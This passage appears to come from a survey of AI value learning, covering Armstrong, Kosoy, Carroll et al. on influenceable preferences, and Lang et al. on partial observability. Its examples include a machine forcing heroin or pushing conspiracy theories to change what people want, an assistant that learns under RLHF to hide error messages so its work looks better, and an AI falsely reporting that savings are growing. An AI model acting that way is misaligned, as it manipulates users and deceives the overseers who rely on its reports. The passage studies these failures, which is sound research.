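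That is a good reply to the charge of rigging, but the first model protects the person only because it is wrong about heroin. A machine that learned how people really respond to a dose would need some way to explain their answers. Even without that knowledge, the machine would supply more heroin if somebody else had given the first dose, because its belief would then be 73%.

Armstrong's answer is that the difficulty lies in the rule for updating beliefs about values. Suppose the machine assumes that people are always right about what they want, and it can predict both answers. It then needs one reward function that makes both correct, such as "heroin is bad when offered and good once forced". If that function is the true one, forcing heroin on the person is the best thing to do. No rigging takes place, because the machine has a single reward function and a single consistent model. (Both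 answers also fit a person who hates having been forced and merely prefers a second dose to withdrawal, so the machine's choice depends on its prior.)

A designer can't simply ban reward functions that depend on circumstances, because people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. A patient may want an operation only if they have agreed to it, so a machine has a legitimate reason to ask for agreement but also a dangerous incentive to pressure the patient into it. Armstrong also imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Most people would let a machine argue for trying strawberries but forbid it to force heroin on anyone, even though the person's answers change in the same way in both cases.

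CIRL helps a little here, as Armstrong accepts, because the person can tell the robot in advance not to give them heroin. But a machine that can already predict when people would object learns little from hearing the objection. It needs the third model in the table, which gives no weight to a "yes" after a dose, and a designer has to supply that judgement.

### A different self in every situation

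In a 2019 proposal, Kosoy drops the assumption that a person has one fixed reward function and treats a life as a game between different selves. The self in situation s assigns value r(s, t) to situation t, and controls only what happens in s. The machine aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no self could get a result it prefers by changing only its own choice. If all the selves agree, this is the ordinary condition for optimal behaviour.

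For example, a walker's short route to a café passes a donut shop. The self at the start would most like to take that route straight to the café, but the self at the shop would stop for a donut, which the first self likes less than taking a detour. The equilibrium is therefore the detour, and a machine can find it without deciding which self is the real one. In the heroin case, the self who has never had a dose decides whether to take one, and refuses.

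The self who dislikes strawberries would refuse those too, so the machine also needs to recognise when a change of mind is an improvement. Kosoy addressed this in work on dialogic reinforcement learning, where the machine asks the user questions. Users sometimes change their minds in ways that don't follow from new evidence by Bayes' rule, so Kosoy treats the user at each point in the history as a separate player, with their own reward function and beliefs. At each point that actually occurs, the machine's choice is compared with the equilibrium value for the user at that moment, and the machine's regret is the sum of the shortfalls.

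This scheme separates beliefs from reward functions, so a user can change in two ways. They can learn more about what they value, which Kosoy calls legitimate, or they can come to value something else. The equilibrium policy encourages the first kind of change and avoids the second. For example, it encourages a user who isn't sure whether they would like strawberries to try one, but keeps heroin away from a user who believes it would replace their present wishes with others.

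This relies on users having sensible beliefs about what will change them. A machine would help someone attend a cult's retreat if that person wrongly expected the retreat to make them wiser. Kosoy points out that the guarantee also fails if the user's beliefs are too complex for the machine to model. The machine might then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but unable to recognise it as one.

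As a safeguard, Kosoy proposes a limit on what the proposal calls dangerousness. Choose an event S, such as the user shutting the machine down. Then

dangerousness = value of following a safe baseline until S − value of following the learning algorithm until S,

where in both cases the best policy by the user's own beliefs takes over after S. If the baseline leads to 80 units of value and the algorithm to 75, the dangerousness is 5. Including what happens after S matters because an algorithm could leave the present unharmed while destroying opportunities that a better machine could have used. Kosoy isn't sure that a useful limit is achievable. If the user needs to hear both sides of a question, the machine can never be certain that one more rebuttal wouldn't have changed their answer.

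A machine that controls someone's surroundings is in the same position as Kosoy's aliens, who could give a copied brain almost any values they liked. It can't learn what the person values by predicting how they would behave in every possible environment, because some environments would change their values. The designer has to specify which environments count as normal, or tell the machine to use the values the person had before it began to influence them.

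### Correct predictions and corrupted evidence

Corruption of a person's values is hard to detect because it can happen without causing any errors in the machine's predictions. Suppose someone has had a dose of heroin, and the machine considers two hypotheses: that the dose showed them what they like, and that it corrupted their values. Both make the same prediction, that the person will ask for more, so a machine that starts with even odds will still have even odds after 1,000 requests.

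In ordinary prediction, a false hypothesis loses probability whenever it predicts worse than its rivals. A machine can also consult the user when its leading hypotheses make different predictions. Neither safeguard works against a hypothesis that is wrong only about the user's values. Kosoy gives an extreme example in which the user lives in a simulation, has completely alien values, and pretends to be human because the circumstances require it. That hypothesis can match every observation, and a machine that acted on it would serve the alien values.

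Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already implies that behaviour alone can't rule such hypotheses out. Corruption makes the problem harder for a designer who has supplied a good human model, because the model may no longer be accurate once the person has been corrupted. Asking the person afterwards doesn't help, since their answers may be unreliable too. The designer therefore has to add assumptions about which events corrupt people and how rare those events are. Delegating to a trusted advisor can help keep the machine away from such events.

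### Whose preferences should the machine serve?

A machine that knew exactly how each experience would change someone would still need a rule for choosing between their earlier and later preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice with a dynamic-reward MDP, which adds a variable θ to an ordinary MDP. θ represents the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ.

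Two definitions follow:

- A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.
- An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it makes θ develop differently from how it would if the machine did nothing.

In the main example, a machine can show a viewer conspiracy theories or do nothing. A sceptical viewer values each theory shown at −100, but seeing one turns the viewer into a believer, who values each at +100. If the machine does nothing, a believer becomes a sceptic again. Doing nothing counts as 0. The table shows which actions are best under each of five objectives over ten rounds.

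| How the machine scores its actions | Viewer starts as a sceptic | Viewer starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| By the viewer's views at the time | Always show (+800) | Always show (+1,000) |
| By the views they end up with | Always show (+1,000) | Always show (+1,000) |
| By the views they started with | Never show (0) | Always show (+1,000) |
| By the views they would have had without the machine | Never show (0) | Show once, then stop (+100) |
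| By all possible views, acting only if none of them would prefer inaction | Never show | Never show |

The first objective judges each moment by what the person wants at that moment, so the machine turns a sceptic into a believer, because nine rounds at +100 outweigh one at −100. Under the third, the machine keeps a believer a believer, although that objective seems to remove any reason to change people. Kosoy's equilibrium between selves gives the same recommendations as the third objective here, since the sceptical self never wants conspiracy theories and the believing self always does.

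The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy qualifies only if it does at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could have. Among those policies, the machine picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without doing worse under another. This does no harm under any of the reward functions, but it often rules out everything except inaction.

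The numbers alone don't determine which row is right. Someone who dreads strawberries and then loves them could have the same rewards as the viewer, and in that case most people would prefer the first row to the last. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either led to undesirable influence in some example or was too cautious to be practical. They assumed that the machine already knew every reward function and how it would change, so better learning would not remove the disagreement.

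Ignoring future changes doesn't prevent influence either. In another of their examples, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial wishes makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though this is worth −10 per step by his later standards.

Making the machine plan less far ahead does not always help either. With the first objective, showing conspiracy theories brings a benefit only from the third round, so a machine that planned two rounds ahead would have no incentive to show them. But clickbait gains attention now and loses trust later, so a machine that plans only one round ahead has the strongest incentive to show it.

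Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already have some of these objectives, though nobody chose them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first row. RLHF for chatbots resembles the second, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. The comparisons are loose, but they fit the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear.

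### When people see only part of what happened

A machine can also distort what it learns without changing anyone's preferences, if people judge its work from incomplete information. RLHF normally assumes that people see everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when this assumption fails.

They assume that a person who sees an observation o, such as a log file, forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of events s produced it. The person then compares two logs by the Boltzmann formula, using the total reward they expect given each log in place of the actual total. If engineers ignore this, the machine learns to maximise how good its work looks. A policy can go wrong in two ways compared with the policy that is truly best:

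- Deceptive inflation: people overestimate its results more, on average, and it looks better to them.
- Overjustification: people underestimate its results less, on average, but the true results are worse.

Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrates both in an interview with Filan (*RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*), using the example of a child who has to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. It is overjustification if the child carries the broom through the living room so that the parents see it, even though another route is quicker and the parents are trying to watch television. Neither definition requires the machine to intend anything, since trial and error during training is enough to produce the behaviour.

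Lang and colleagues proved that if events fully determine what people see, and the policy that looks best isn't the best, that policy must show at least one of these two faults. In their numerical example, a software assistant has installed a driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which makes a failure one point worse. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have never tried or to have hidden a failure.

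| What the assistant does next | True average total | Average total as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A hidden failure has a true total of −5. The user sees a log showing only the driver and estimates the total as −2, halfway between 1 and −5. Hiding errors therefore looks better than logging them, and RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. In this example, logging errors looks better only if the user is more than 83% sure that such a log means a hidden failure.

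A user's suspicion can also lead the assistant to make a worse choice. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop, for a total of 1, but the user would estimate that total at −4.4. Trying and logging the errors averages −2.5, both in fact and in the user's estimate. The assistant therefore engages in overjustification, attempting an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything. Filan suggests that some overjustification may be worthwhile, because it keeps people informed about how well the system works.

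### Modelling what the person believes

If the learner goes wrong because it ignores what people believe, a natural remedy is to include their beliefs in its model of the human. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. With the correct belief model, the machine chose the right policy in three of them, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

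It still got the case in the table above wrong. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. If the user thinks both are equally likely, their feedback shows only that the two kinds of success are worth 11 points on average. Both could be worth 11, or success with logging could be worth 1 and success with suppression 21. On the second reading, suppressing errors is by far the better policy, and no amount of feedback based on these logs would correct that reading.

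Lang and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Even unlimited comparisons cannot rule out a change to the reward function if, for every observation the person could make, the change averages to zero under their beliefs. When no such change affects the total reward of any sequence of events, the feedback determines those totals, apart from a constant that doesn't affect decisions. In that case, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's results, though the size of the error depends on the problem.

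Nobody really forms a belief about every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security flaw. Their model contains

- a list of features the person cares about,
- how strongly each feature is really present,
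- how strongly the person believes it is present, and
- the reward the person attaches to each feature, which the machine has to infer.

The true value of an outcome is the sum, over its features, of each feature's reward multiplied by its real strength. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths the person believes the features have. In an early experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. A machine that took into account their belief that the hand had grasped the ball could attribute the praise to grasping.

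One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns code with a security flaw that the reviewer doesn't notice. Suppose the reviewer gives such a program a score of 1 because it works. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any program, the feedback contains no information about flaws, and a reward function that favours them fits it perfectly. Now suppose the reviewer notices the flaw in a second program that works equally well, and scores it −3. Given what the reviewer believed in each case, a machine can infer that working code is worth 1 and a flaw −4, and correct the first score to −3. A machine that ignored beliefs would have to treat the difference in scores as noise, because the two programs have the same features.

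Lang and Forré call a model of the human complete if feedback determines the true value of every outcome. This holds whenever every combination of features that really occurs can be produced by adding and subtracting the combinations people believe they see. People can therefore miss some flaws, as long as they notice others and the machine's model correctly specifies which ones they notice.

That knowledge is hard to get, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody can list a person's features exactly. They show that the machine can use a substitute model that covers the true one, meaning that it can represent every pairing of values and feedback that the true model allows. If the substitute is also complete, the machine infers the right values from it. A broader model is more likely to cover the true one, but it may leave more ambiguity and never leaves less, so it needs more varied feedback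 to be complete.

Lang and Forré suggest, but haven't tested, building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, which researchers can partly translate into concepts that people understand. The machine would also need to estimate what a person believed about each piece of work, and an error in that estimate could hide the flaws that matter.

Lang and colleagues also leave out the increasingly common case in which the machine reports to people on its own work. They imagine an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. What the person sees then depends on the machine's reports as well as on what happened. Learning by teaching relies on such reports, so it needs operators who can check the results for themselves.
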